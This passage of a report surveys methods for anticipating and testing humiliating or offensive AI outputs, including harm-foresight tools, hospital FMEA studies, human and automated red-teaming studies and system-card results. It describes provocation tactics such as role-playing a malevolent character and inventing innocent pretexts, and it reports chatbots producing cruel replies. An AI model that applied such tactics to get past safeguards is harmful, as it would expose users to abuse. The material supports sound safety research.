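Tang and colleagues tested the original version of RiskLens on 50 products not used in its training. They compared its top five incidents for each product with those from a simpler program that used only the similarity of the descriptions. GPT-4o chose the more relevant incident in each pair without being told which program each came from. It picked the RiskLens incident in 212 of 246 comparisons, or 86.2 percent.

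Some of RiskLens's choices look sensible. For an email marketing tool, it found a case in which researchers had used ChatGPT to write convincing phishing emails, whereas the simpler program found one in which Amazon's Alexa had suggested a dangerous physical challenge.

However, GPT-4o, which judged the results, had also supplied the training data. It had rated the relevance of 50,000 pairs of products and incidents, and Tang and colleagues had set RiskLens's weights to reproduce those ratings. The simpler program had no such training, so RiskLens would probably have won even if GPT-4o's ratings were a poor measure of relevance.

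Tang and colleagues checked 50 of the comparisons by hand. One author made the choices, a second verified them, and they matched GPT-4o's in 86 percent of cases. This is some evidence that GPT-4o's judgments of relevance are reasonable, but the researchers built RiskLens, so they are not ideal judges of it. RiskLens also won 85.3 percent of comparisons for 150 products announced later, again with GPT-4o as judge. With the extra features it won 91.4 percent, but Tang and colleagues had also changed the judging criteria, so the two results are not directly comparable.

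Twenty-one graduate students and researchers also tried RiskLens. They drew up a plan for assessing a product's risks, explored the recommended incidents and then revised the plan. They rated the revised plans higher on all 11 qualities in the questionnaire, including completeness and rigour. The study had no comparison group, so the higher ratings may have come from spending more time on the plan. One participant said the incidents made a rating that had started as a gut feeling "feel more defensible". That could help somebody persuade a manager, but it doesn't show that the rating is correct.

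### Experts, lay people and affected groups

Buçinca and colleagues also interviewed nine specialists in responsible AI, who listed harms themselves before reading the tool's examples. All nine found sensible harms in the examples that they thought they would have missed. One had forgotten how stressful the work of human content moderators is, and another had not connected a refused loan with mental health. By the experts' own account, lay people and a language model can add to an expert's list. The study did not measure what the experts could have added to the lay people's lists.

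Expertise can also lead people to rule harms out. One specialist read an example about job applicants' emotions and attributed the harm to "the nature of hiring processes" instead of the AI system. A reviewer could likewise attribute the distress of the patient with the hospital letter to the cancer itself, even though the software put the news in the first line of a summary and its designers could have made it work differently.

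ECHO, a method that Tantalaki and colleagues first published in December 2025, relies mainly on lay people. The researchers recruited 251 students, mostly in computer science and related subjects, and gave them a one-hour lecture on bias and harm. Each student then read two of 40 scenarios in which an AI system for hiring or diagnosis was biased, and chose up to two likely harms from a list. The researchers also had ChatGPT judge the same scenarios and pooled its answers with the students'.

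The students mostly chose lost opportunities as the harm to individual job applicants, and damage to health and well-being as the harm to individual patients. When asked about harm to groups, they often chose "demeaning" for applicants and "stereotyping" for patients. Students with little training can therefore recognise that a hiring system might degrade a group, even when the scenario describes only a technical fault.

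Recognising a harm on a list is much easier than thinking of it, though. The questionnaire gave people no way to report, for example, that a shaved head can be a sign of mourning. Some students also chose technology-facilitated violence for scenarios that contained no violence. Only about 16 people judged each scenario, so most of the finer patterns are uncertain. The pooling also makes it impossible to compare the students with ChatGPT.

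ECHO's scenarios describe marginalised applicants and patients, among others, but Tantalaki and colleagues did not recruit participants from those groups. They note that some students may have relevant experience as patients or job applicants, but that this cannot replace first-hand accounts. None of these experiments gave a tool to people from an affected group and compared their predictions with experts' predictions. The case for consulting such people rests on what they know rather than on a measured advantage. For example, a Hindu reviewer would recognise the shaved head immediately.

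Some of the specialists whom Buçinca and colleagues interviewed worried that teams would stop thinking and spend their time sorting through the tool's suggestions, or copy them into a form. They disagreed about whether a team should use the tool at the start or only after making its own list of harms. Learning about dangers they could not prevent made some Farsight users anxious. One feared that warnings would use up people's "empathy quota" and distract them from more useful work.

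### Whether the imagined harms come true

All these experiments measure how many harms people list, what kinds they choose, or how useful they find a tool, but none measures whether the harms later happened.

Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, counted 37,401 mentions of risk in the descriptions that developers had published with their models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. They compared these with 967 risks from academic and industry frameworks and with 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database.

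Discrimination and toxic content made up 44 percent of the developers' mentions and 27 percent of the incidents. Malicious use, in which someone uses a model to harm another person, made up only 4 percent of the developers' mentions, compared with 17 percent of the researchers' risks and 22 percent of the incidents.

The 44 percent is weak evidence of foresight. Most of the risk sections contained only an unfilled template or a pointer to another model's description, and many of the rest were copies. Rao and colleagues counted the duplicates, so a sentence that a thousand developers had pasted counted a thousand times. Many entries were also too vague to be proved wrong, such as one developer's warning that a model "is not immune from issues that plague modern large language models". More importantly, the comparison concerns whole categories, and a developer who warns of bias in one model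 has not predicted an incident involving another.

Hospitals have checked predictions more directly. In failure mode and effects analysis, a method from engineering, a team goes through a process step by step, lists what could go wrong and scores each failure. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) studied two teams at English hospitals that used the method on a pair of antibiotics. It compared the teams' lists with 22 incidents that staff had reported over three years.

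The teams had listed the type of failure behind 13 of the 22 incidents, or 59 percent. With so few incidents, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 39 to 77 percent. Seven of the nine failures they missed were omitted doses, the most commonly reported problem. The incidents had happened before the teams met, so in principle somebody could have looked them up. The teams may have concentrated on what could go wrong when staff gave the drug and overlooked the possibility that nobody would give it.

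They were worse at judging likelihood. They expected most of the failures to recur at least monthly, whereas the staff who reported similar incidents mostly thought a recurrence unlikely. Underreporting may explain some of this gap, but the gap is still a reason to be cautious about the likelihood scores in a release review.

*Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* reports a similar result at a British radiotherapy centre, whose analysis of lung treatment failed to anticipate 13 of 38 incidents, about a third. The teams in both studies were analysing procedures that they knew well and that had a limited number of steps. A chatbot can produce almost any sentence for almost anyone, so a product team would probably foresee a smaller share of what goes wrong.

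*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a checked prediction for AI itself. The researchers estimated how likely each request in a set was to produce a particular bad output, such as help with making dangerous chemicals. The highest probability in a set rises predictably as the set grows. They used this pattern to forecast what would happen with up to a thousand times as many requests, and the forecasts matched the results well. A company could use the method to estimate how often a chatbot will insult users after release. But someone must first choose which behaviour to forecast, and the method doesn't predict whom the outputs will hurt.

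### An experiment with sealed predictions

A decisive test would record predictions before a release and check them against what happened afterwards. No published study appears to have done this for AI products and the people they upset or degrade.

Suppose the organisers recruit 40 features due for release. Five groups receive the same description of each feature and the same amount of time: experts without a tool, experts with a harm generator, experts with an incident search, lay people, and people from groups that the feature might affect. Each prediction must name the person hurt, the output and the circumstances, and give the probability that the harm will happen within a year. An independent body seals the predictions and, after release, collects complaints and surveys users and bystanders. Judges who do not know which group made a prediction then decide whether it matches a reported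 harm.

The organisers would need at least two scores, because a longer list is likely to catch more harms. If five kinds of harm occur and one group predicted three of them in a list of ten, it foresaw 60 percent of the harms, and 30 percent of its predictions came true. A group that predicted four of the five in a list of a hundred foresaw 80 percent of the harms, but only 4 percent of its predictions came true. The second group would score much higher on Farsight's main measure, the number of harms listed, but a product team with a week to prepare might prefer the first group's list.

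The probabilities could be scored separately, using the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the harm happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. Someone who gave an 80 percent chance to a harm that happened would score (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and someone who gave it 20 percent would score 0.64. This would penalise people who call every harm likely, as the hospital teams tended to do.

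The hardest problem is that a useful prediction can prevent the harm it describes. If the phone company reads that a bereaved mother may see a cheerful caption and changes the feature, the prediction will look like a false alarm. Keeping the predictions secret avoids this, but the organisers might then knowingly let somebody be badly hurt. They could pass on the most serious warnings and leave them out of the scoring, but the scoring would then miss the cases that matter most.

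A safer version would use features already on the market, so nobody would go without a warning that could have helped. These would be features for which the company has never published the complaints, and forecasters would see only the descriptions from before release. The organisers would have to exclude forecasters who had heard about the problems, including language models whose training text might mention them.

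Either version would need large products, because even a four-week trial of the caption feature on 50,000 phones would probably produce no complaints.

A company could begin more simply by checking complaints about a product against its dated impact assessment and marking each one as foreseen or new. It would then know what share of its known failures somebody had written down in advance, though the check would miss people who never complain and would not be a fair comparison of tools. *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops* describes a similar check in a clinic, where a safety officer compared new incident reports with the existing list of possible failures.

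## Red-teaming by people

Red-teaming tests a list of imagined harms by having people try to provoke them. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, trace the term to the American military of the 1960s, where a "red team" modelled the behaviour of the Soviet Union. Computer security specialists later adopted the method. According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), few people in AI had heard of it when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Less than a year later, DEF CON, a hacker conference, hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time.

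### Running a session

Suppose a company is about to sell libraries the assistant that called older visitors hopeless with computers. The team begins with its impact assessment and picks a few harms narrow enough to test. "Replies that belittle visitors for their age, disability or poor English" is more useful than "offensive output" because testers know what to look for and who is at risk. Most of those people will never use the assistant.

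Feffer and colleagues list questions for a team to answer before it starts testing, including which version of the system it is testing, which safeguards are switched on, why it chose these harms over others and how much risk it would accept. The version matters because a small edit to the system can invalidate the results. xAI's change to Grok's instructions, for example, did damage within hours.

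Next, the company recruits testers. Specialists usually get more time and freedom than crowdworkers, whom companies hire online for short tasks. In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined, crowdworkers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task and tended to stick to the harm that was easiest to provoke. The library company might recruit a few librarians, several people over seventy, some recent immigrants and someone experienced in getting round safeguards.

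Instructions to testers can be open, letting them seek hurtful replies in any way they like, or scripted, giving each tester a particular harm, group and situation. Either way, good testers rarely stop at the first reply. They rephrase the request, continue the conversation, repeat the same message in case the answer varies, and change one word to see whether a different group gets a different answer. Testers taking a hostile approach may also invent an innocent reason for a nasty request or ask the assistant to play an unpleasant character.

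Someone other than the tester should then rate the replies, because a person who has spent half an hour trying to provoke an insult may be too ready to see one. Raters will disagree, for the reasons found in rating studies.

Red-teaming findings have to reach someone who can change the product. A useful report contains the whole conversation, the version of the assistant tested, how often the reply recurred when the tester repeated the attempt, and who would be hurt. One named person should be responsible for the repair. After the repair, the testers repeat the attempt and check that the assistant has not started to refuse harmless questions about old age.

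### Almost 39,000 attempts with open instructions

The best-known early study is Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022). Between November 2021 and June 2022, 324 American crowdworkers talked to an AI assistant and tried to make it "say obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". They got a short list of example topics but no definition of "harmful". At each turn the assistant offered two replies, and the worker chose the more harmful one. This gave workers two chances to get a harmful reply and gave Anthropic data for training safer models. Most conversations lasted one to four turns, after which workers scored their own success from 0 to 4.

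The red-teamers made 38,961 attempts to get harmful output from the assistant and considered about 35 percent of them successful. Reviewers labelled a sample of 1,000 attempts by subject, and the most common were discrimination, and hate speech or offensive language. Attempts to get the assistant to help with lying, cheating and other non-violent misconduct succeeded relatively often, perhaps because such requests are subtler.

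Ganguli and colleagues randomly assigned the workers to several versions of the assistant. The version that was hardest to get harmful replies from generated sixteen replies each time and showed the workers only the two that another model judged least harmful. But the researchers thought it often stayed harmless by evading the question.

About 50 people made roughly 80 percent of the attempts, an average of more than 600 each. Most workers earned a fixed sum per set of five conversations, so they could earn more by working quickly, and some reused a template to ask for insults about one group after another. Of the 115 workers who answered a survey about themselves, 94 were white, 10 were Black, one was Hispanic, and none had difficulty hearing.

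Ganguli and colleagues knew that their collection of almost 39,000 attempts to elicit harmful outputs was incomplete, because a few Anthropic employees had informally found successful methods that do not appear in it. One was to ask the assistant to play a malevolent character.

### Assigned targets

Google researchers tried the scripted approach in *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024). In January 2024, 225 testers held 8,360 conversations with a chatbot. A program wrote each tester's instructions by combining a rule to get the chatbot to break, a level of aggression and a type of use, such as looking for information or entertainment. If the rule concerned hate speech or stereotypes, the instructions also named a target group by race, gender or both. Testers chose their own topic and had no reason to rush, because the researchers paid them for their time. Conversations averaged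 16 turns.

This spread the attempts fairly evenly across the groups, except for a few, such as non-binary people and Hispanic men, for which the researchers could not recruit enough participants. It also showed that the chatbot was more likely to produce stereotypes about some groups of women of colour than about white men, although neither race nor gender alone made a significant difference.

Weidinger and colleagues concluded that open instructions had not led testers to cover a broader range of subjects than scripts had. They compared the subjects of their own conversations with those from Anthropic's study and from DEF CON. Anthropic's workers had concentrated on crime and other malicious uses, and many DEF CON participants had tried to obtain passwords and personal data. The comparison is rough because the three exercises used different systems and had different aims.

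Weidinger and colleagues also tested whether people are better at provoking the chatbot when the attack targets a group they belong to. They planned for members to make half of the attacks on each group and outsiders the other half. Members were not significantly better.

Matching affected the ratings. Raters from the targeted group judged that the chatbot had broken the hate speech rule in 50 percent of conversations, compared with 41 percent for outsiders. For stereotypes, the figures were 44 and 41 percent, a gap that could easily be due to chance. (The paper gives a combined figure for outsiders as 30 percent in the text and 39 percent in a table, but neither can be an average of 41 and 41.) Raters from the targeted group objected more often to indirect references and flattering stereotypes. Outsiders were more likely to excuse a reply because it included a disclaimer.

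On this evidence, a company that can afford only a few people from an affected group should probably ask them to judge the replies. But a success rate counts only how often testers get the model to break a rule, so members of the group and outsiders could succeed equally often and still find different problems.

### Failures without an attacker

Participants in both studies were told to attack the model. This is a sensible way to look for failures like Tay, whose users wanted it to be racist, or the posts about Will Stancil that Grok's users requested. It is much less suitable for finding failures that happen without an attack. Vidhay Reddy was doing his homework when he received the message telling him to die, and nobody was trying to provoke a failure when Facebook put Rebecca Meyer's face among the party drawings.

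Weidinger and colleagues provide some rare evidence on the difference. They mixed conversations that real users had flagged for undesirable chatbot behaviour with conversations from the three red-teaming exercises, then sorted them all by similarity into twenty clusters. The table shows combined figures for some of those clusters.

| Subject of conversation | Flagged by real users | STAR | Anthropic | DEF CON |
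|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice and recommendations | 30% | 1% | 1% | Under 1% |
| Software and image analysis | 13% | 0% | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| Racism, bias and hatred of groups | 6% | 51% | 15% | 7% |

Almost a third of the flagged conversations were about advice, a subject the testers rarely raised. Flags are an imperfect measure of harm, because users also flag problems such as faulty code, and a person whom a chatbot disparages in someone else's conversation can't flag it. Even so, people trying to break a system evidently talk to it about different things than people who want its help.

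The testing tools can also keep testers from finding ordinary failures. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that their testers could not upload documents, so the testers could not have found a summary that told a man his cancer had spread, or meeting notes that belittled a colleague's stammer.

*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) includes a practitioner's example of a cruel answer to an innocent question. Someone asked a model whether using a mobile phone for a long time would affect their eyesight. In English, the model replied that it would inevitably ruin their vision and added sarcastically that going blind now would save trouble later. In Chinese, it told the user not to worry and to keep using the phone. A tester who spoke only one of the languages would have seen half the problem, and one looking for slurs would probably not have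 asked the question.

A company can also run sessions to look for offensive, distressing or humiliating outputs in ordinary use. Testers would do routine jobs with realistic material, such as summarising hospital letters or describing family photographs, and mark anything they would not want to read about themselves or a relative. These sessions are slower than hostile testing because most outputs will be fine. Hostile testing is efficient for the harms it looks for because it concentrates on the requests most likely to go wrong.

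### Testers from a stereotyped group

Members of a stereotyped group may notice offensive outputs that outsiders excuse, which is a reason to recruit them as testers. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) examines how this work affects them. The researchers recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside the Seoul area. Koreans have a derogatory word for such universities, *jibangdae*, and their graduates face prejudice in hiring, friendship and marriage. Outsiders may not recognise the stereotype because it is easy to defend as a fair judgement of merit.

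The participants were between 19 and 38 years old. In online sessions, they had 20 minutes of training on bias and red-teaming, then spent 45 minutes trying to get a chatbot, usually ChatGPT, to produce harmful statements about people like themselves. They could use general templates for provoking a model, and they judged the replies themselves. They made 82 attempts and counted 52 as successes, 16 as failures and 14 as too ambiguous to judge.

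Many participants based their red-teaming attempts on their own experience. One, a private tutor, had heard that parents in some districts want only tutors from prestigious universities, and made the chatbot imitate such a parent. Another said that somebody who had not experienced the stereotype "can't ask deeper questions".

The participants found some crude abuse, but the most common harm was less obvious. In 35 cases, the chatbot assumed that regional universities or their students were inferior. In 27 cases, it described discrimination as a fact of life, and some replies advised the person to overcome it by their own efforts. The participants considered this advice harmful because it treated the prejudice as their problem to solve, though an outsider might think it sensible careers advice.

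Outsiders would plausibly have missed some of this, but the study can't show that because none took part. The STAR result about indirect references is evidence that members judge such replies differently, but not that they are better at provoking them.

Kim and colleagues measured participants' state of mind immediately before and after the task. The effect size below is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the individual changes, and a value of 1 is large.

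| Measure | Change | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Distress at that moment | Rose | 1.08 |
| Negative feelings | Rose | 1.00 |
| Awareness of being stereotyped | Rose | 0.71 |
| Esteem for the group | Fell | 0.47 |
| Personal self-esteem | No significant change | |
| Positive feelings | No significant change | |

The fall in esteem for the group is the least certain result. It only just reached the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.049), and the researchers tested about ten measures, so it could be due to chance. The fall, if real, was mainly in how participants thought other people saw the group and in how they saw their own worth as members. Their private opinion of the group did not change significantly.

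One participant said the replies hurt because a chatbot learns from what people write, so "it feels like the whole world is speaking to me". Several others concluded that people around them probably thought such things in private. A remark that seems to sum up public opinion is harder to dismiss than a remark from one bigot.

No experiment has tested how people feel when an AI system degrades them, but this study comes close. Its participants had asked for the insults and knew that it was a test, yet their distress rose sharply. The study had no comparison group, so the rise may be partly due to 45 minutes of hard work on a painful subject rather than to the replies. Participants rated the effort at 8.4 out of 10. The study also took no later measurements, so nobody knows how long the effects lasted.

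Participants reported benefits only in the interviews. They said they felt proud when an attack succeeded, understood better how easily people can manipulate chatbots, and felt they were protecting others like them. Fourteen of the 20 wanted more time, and most were willing to take part again. Some found the chatbot's answer comforting when an attack failed because it rejected the stereotype. These accounts are believable, but participants may have been polite to researchers who had just looked after them, and the questionnaire recorded no rise in positive feelings.

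Some participants felt both pride and hurt. One was angry because her attacks had worked so well. Another, whose attacks all failed, was ashamed of having repeatedly tried to get a chatbot to call him inferior.

### Protecting the testers

Kim and colleagues took unusual care to protect participants. They warned applicants what to expect and turned away seven whose answers to a trauma questionnaire suggested they were at risk. Participants could stop at any time and still receive full pay. Researchers trained in counselling psychology watched for signs of distress, and afterwards participants did a breathing exercise, were debriefed and were offered free counselling. Even so, five of the 20 reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. Their reactions included a pounding heart, shame and a feeling that their future might not turn out well. No participant reported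 lasting distress. Because everybody got the same protections, the study can't show which ones helped.

Ganguli and colleagues report that Anthropic's crowdworkers had milder experiences, enjoying the task and feeling no significant negative emotions. The published scores, however, come only from the people who reviewed the conversations afterwards. In 49 responses from 15 reviewers, the average rating for "upset" was 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 4. The survey was optional, so anyone who found the work unbearable may not have answered.

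Those reviewers had several protections that other companies could copy. They could preview each conversation and skip it, were paid by the hour with no quota, and shared a chat channel with one another and the researchers. The crowdworkers who attacked the model got clear warnings, advice to take breaks and permission to avoid any subject they found too painful.

If testers are allowed to avoid the subjects that hurt them most, the people best able to recognise a humiliating output will tend not to look for it. Kim's participants had no such choice, because the painful subject was the purpose of the session. A company could divide the work, so that people from the affected group suggest situations and judge short extracts while outsiders conduct the long, hostile conversations. The STAR results suggest that this would lead to only slightly fewer successful attacks, but nobody in these studies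 tried it.

Commercial testers may get much less help. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or closely related work at technology companies, universities and government projects. Most of the companies offered no formal psychological support. One tester said that "we have to take responsibility for maintaining our own mental health". Another said managers at her company had gradually moved the checking of AI-generated pornography from men to women, partly because men had complained about its effects on them and the managers thought women less likely to leave. This account comes mainly from one of only two women in the study, so it doesn't show how common the practice is.

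### Who decides what to test

Even a well-run session finds only the harms someone chose to look for. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 people in eight countries who create or reuse collections of test prompts. Fifteen were PhD students and only three worked in industry, so the study is better evidence about research than about company practice.

Ten of the 22 practitioners reused existing collections, and usually adopted their categories of harm. One concentrated on illegal advice because he thought it more serious than false news about celebrities. That ranking is defensible, but it drops a harm to bystanders in favour of misuse by users. Another practitioner's team, building a collection about stigma, kept only the stigmas that seemed reasonable to them and to people living in the United States. They would probably have left out prejudice against Korean regional universities.

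Nineteen of the 22 tested only single exchanges, in which the tester sends one message and judges one reply. Microsoft blamed long conversations for the hostility of its Bing chatbot, so single-exchange tests could have missed that hostility. None of the 22 had worked on red-teaming with experts from outside computer science, although some thought it would help.

Ren and colleagues found different pressures inside organisations. Red-teaming usually began after developers had built the product, and sometimes just before release, when a serious finding meant expensive changes. One tester's boss hinted that the team should let the system's defenders (the "blue team") win. In one government project, six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers.

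Some testers worked from lists of forbidden words. At a social media company, four people divided one up to check a bot that comments on users' posts. An expert who tested a government chatbot had a list of 4,000 to 5,000 terms. This method is quick and easy to document, but testers using it would miss comments that are hurtful only in context, such as "Bold new haircut!" under a photograph of a man in mourning.

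Few of the testers used any research on the people who would use the product. When Ren and colleagues asked whom they were trying to protect, they gave vague answers, such as teenagers in general or only the company's customers. An engineer at an online shop said her company would try to be the second worst in the industry on safety, since the safest company "sacrifice[s] customer experience". Seventeen interviews can't establish how common such attitudes are, but they do show that a company can truthfully say it carries out red-teaming while discouraging its testers from finding much.

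### The charge of security theatre

Feffer and colleagues examined whether red-teaming is security theatre, meaning visible precautions that reassure people without making them much safer. They reviewed 104 research papers and public reports of six exercises, including Microsoft's work on Bing Chat, and found no agreement on what red-teaming is, who should do it or what a report should contain. All six exercises found problematic behaviour, and none led to a decision not to release the model. Companies published specific examples of bad outputs in only three of the six cases, and outsiders often couldn't tell whether anybody had fixed the problems.

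Feffer and colleagues argue that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to theatre, though they do not call the practice useless. They also argue that without an agreed scope, a company can claim to have red-teamed a system after almost any amount of work. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* adds that current practice focuses too narrowly on technical weaknesses in models. Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) acknowledges "a healthy dose of skepticism" about whether the method works.

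None of the six exercises stopped a release, but this is weak evidence about the industry as a whole. Feffer and colleagues did not choose the six to represent the full range of practice. They also relied on what companies had disclosed, so they could not count products that a company had quietly dropped.

Feffer and colleagues think that too much effort has gone into harms whose definition people dispute, such as hate speech, and that this has encouraged models to refuse harmless requests. Of the 104 papers, 69 dealt only with disputed harms, while 19 dealt only with harms on which people agree, such as leaks of private data. But people can nearly always dispute whether an output is offensive or humiliating, so moving effort away from disputed harms would leave such outputs even less examined. Feffer and colleagues also suggest that teams define the harm and justify the definition before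 they start, which would address much of their criticism while letting teams continue to test for offence and humiliation.

The best reply to this criticism is that red-teaming finds kinds of failure that nobody had listed. Feffer and colleagues themselves report that each of the six exercises revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Anthropic's reviewers labelled many of the crowdworkers' attempts "Other" because they did not fit any of the prepared subjects. Kim's participants objected to advice that no list of insults would contain. Once testers find a new kind of failure, the company can look for others like it.

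Red-teaming cannot show how often such failures will happen. If testers get an insult in 30 of 100 attempts, the share of customers who get one could still be below 1 percent, because customers do not choose their messages to provoke insults. The success rate also depends on the testers, and Ganguli and colleagues found that some were much more effective than others. A company can learn which of two versions of a system is easier to provoke by randomly assigning testers from the same pool to each, as Ganguli and colleagues did. To estimate how many customers either version would hurt, it needs a sample of real customer messages.

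## Automated tests and what a clean result means

A company can automate much of its testing by having one program send the system thousands of requests and another judge the replies. Such tests are cheap enough to repeat after every change, so they could catch a bad edit before release, such as the one that made Grok produce antisemitic replies. They also spare people from reading most of the abusive text.

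### The test loop

Suppose the company that sells the library assistant wants to know how often its replies belittle visitors. An automated test has five steps:

1. Somebody writes down what counts as a failure, such as a reply that presents visitors as less capable because of their age, disability or poor English.
2. The company collects prompts. Librarians can write a fixed set, or another language model can produce new ones from an instruction such as "ask for help with a visitor over seventy".
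3. A program sends each prompt to the assistant, usually several times because the replies vary.
4. An automated grader, usually another AI model, reads each prompt and reply and decides whether the reply fits the definition of a failure.
5. The program divides the number of failures by the number of replies, and the company compares this failure rate with a threshold it chose beforehand.

Fixed prompts make it easy to compare two versions of the assistant, because both get the same questions. But developers gradually adjust a system to do well on questions they know, whether they mean to or not. New prompts avoid this and cover more situations, though a score may then improve only because the questions were easier.

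Graders miss some bad replies and flag some harmless ones. Suppose 3 of 3,000 replies belittle somebody, and the grader catches two of them but also flags 1 percent of the harmless replies. It will flag 32 replies, 30 of them harmless, and the measured failure rate will be about ten times the real one. A person therefore has to read the flagged replies. Somebody should also read a sample of the others, although a sample of a few hundred would probably not include the one bad reply the grader missed.

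### From unfinished sentences to simulated users

*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020), the best-known early test of this kind, gave models the first halves of almost 100,000 sentences from web pages and had them continue each one 25 times. Perspective API, a Google program that estimates how likely readers are to find a text toxic, scored the continuations. GPT-3 produced at least one toxic continuation for about half of the harmless beginnings. Even a model that produces toxic text only 3 percent of the time has about an even chance of doing so at least once in 25 attempts.

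In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used one language model to write half a million test questions for another, a chatbot from the AI company DeepMind. A third program classified about 3.7 percent of the chatbot's replies as offensive. The researchers then trained the question-writing model by rewarding it for provoking offensive replies. One version drew them with more than 40 percent of its questions, but most of those questions asked what the chatbot would do if it were invisible, so the test would have revealed little beyond that one weakness.

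Developers now use harder and more varied test material. They publish many of their results in system cards, which describe a model's tests and safeguards. OpenAI explains in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that its older standard tests had become too easy to show progress. It now relies on conversations that resemble difficult ones from real use, attacking programs that change their strategy after each reply, and simulated users who hold long conversations about their mental health. The grader checks whether a reply breaks the company's written policies.

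OpenAI runs most of these tests on the model alone, without the filters used in the finished product. For its image generator ChatGPT Images 2.0, OpenAI tested the whole system, including filters, with requests designed to produce forbidden pictures. Testing the model alone can reveal weaknesses that a filter hides, while testing the whole system better indicates what the public will see.

### Hate, harassment and distress in system cards

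The figures below come from OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, published in October 2025. They give the share of replies that followed company policy for two versions of GPT-5.

| Subject | August version | October version |
|---|---|---|
| Hate without threats | 80.0% | 85.3% |
| Hate with threats | 78.0% | 79.1% |
| Threatening harassment | 65.3% | 70.6% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 50.7% | 97.6% |
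| Mental health | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Intent to self-harm | 87.4% | 93.3% |

GPT-5 scored 85.3 percent on hate, but OpenAI had chosen difficult cases, so the failure rate of about one in seven does not apply to conversations in general. To estimate how often users would encounter a failure, one also needs to know how common such cases are. If one conversation in 10,000 resembled them, a million conversations would include 100 such cases and about 15 failures. If one in 100 did, there would be about 1,500 failures. Ordinary conversations could add more failures, which this test would not detect.

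The comparison between versions can also make the newer one look better than it is, because OpenAI builds these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. Suppose two models each fail on a tenth of all prompts, and their failures are independent. If a company keeps only the prompts that the old model failed, the old model will score 0 percent and the new one 90 percent. OpenAI acknowledges this effect in its tests of attempts to get round safeguards, where it expected older models to score lower because it had designed the prompts to make them fail. The same effect may explain some of the jump from 27 to 93 percent on mental health, though some of it is probably real, since OpenAI had set out to improve ChatGPT's replies in such conversations.

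GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, did at least as well as its predecessor on the company's safety tests and better in the simulated conversations on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. Its score for hateful requests that combined text and images fell slightly, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Anthropic reported in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that the model gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than the company's recent models. In longer exchanges it did about as well as Mythos 5. Anthropic also tests replies about suicide, self-harm and disordered eating, and it uses the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering. In one example from this benchmark, an older and a younger person try to book a taxi by phone, and the model is asked which of them struggled with the technology.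 If the text doesn't give the answer, the model should say so. A model could pass this test and still write that older people are hopeless with computers, because stereotypes are easier to avoid in multiple-choice questions than in free writing.

Both companies' tests protect some bystanders. If a model refuses to write a threatening message, the person it was meant for never receives it. But such tests start from a request that breaks the rules, and the notes that mocked a speaker's stammer came from a proper one, "summarise this meeting". None of the headings in Anthropic's card concerns humiliation or the people an output describes. Nor do the headings on model safety and health in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers a model called GPT-6.1 Terra.

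OpenAI's tests for users under 18 have a similar gap. Their six categories are sexual content, eating disorders, self-harm, emotional reliance, gore, and age-restricted goods and dangerous activities. None is for insults or bullying. The tests also concern young users, but sexualisation and sexual exploitation can harm children who have never used the system. These harms make up most of the largest category in Jiao and colleagues' collection of incidents involving children.

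### What developers report and what practitioners can use

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) examined 186 reports that developers published when they released a model. It scored each report from 0 to 3 for how much detail it gave about tests in seven areas, including representational harm, environmental costs and the working conditions of content moderators. On representational harm, Google's reports averaged 2.0, OpenAI's 1.47 and Anthropic's 1.22. The scores measure only how fully a company described its tests, so Google's higher average does not mean that its tests were better or its models less offensive.

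Reporting on bias had declined over time, although it recovered in the last quarter studied. The researchers also interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models. One, from a commercial developer, described bias as "not a priority right now" and said the company played it down because of the political climate. Another said businesses worry about toxic language because they see it as a risk to their reputation, and see bias as less of one. If that is typical, a slur will get more attention than a polite reply that treats older people as helpless.

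Outside researchers gave far more detail than developers, scoring 2.64 on average compared with 0.77. But the gap probably exaggerates how much more careful the outsiders were. Reuel and colleagues found the outside studies by searching for work on these subjects, whereas a developer's report scored 0 for any subject it left out.

The twelve practitioners whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed in 2024 seldom used these outsiders' tests on their own products. No published tool or dataset had been useful to more than one or two of them. Half were uncomfortable using any public benchmark, because a model may have seen the questions in training. Several had found entries with obviously wrong labels. One had examined a dataset that was meant to reveal gender bias in hate speech detection and found that many examples merely contained words about gender.

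Others had trouble fitting the tests into their work. Some put off measuring a harm if they had no clear way to fix it. This is understandable when time is short, but it means that the harms that are hardest to fix get the least attention. One practitioner's organisation preferred a short list of cases that a system must pass before release, "the 30 cases that should not fail if we change anything". Such a list is useful for catching old mistakes that have returned, but 30 clean results are very weak evidence about a million future replies.

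### No failures in 3,000 tests

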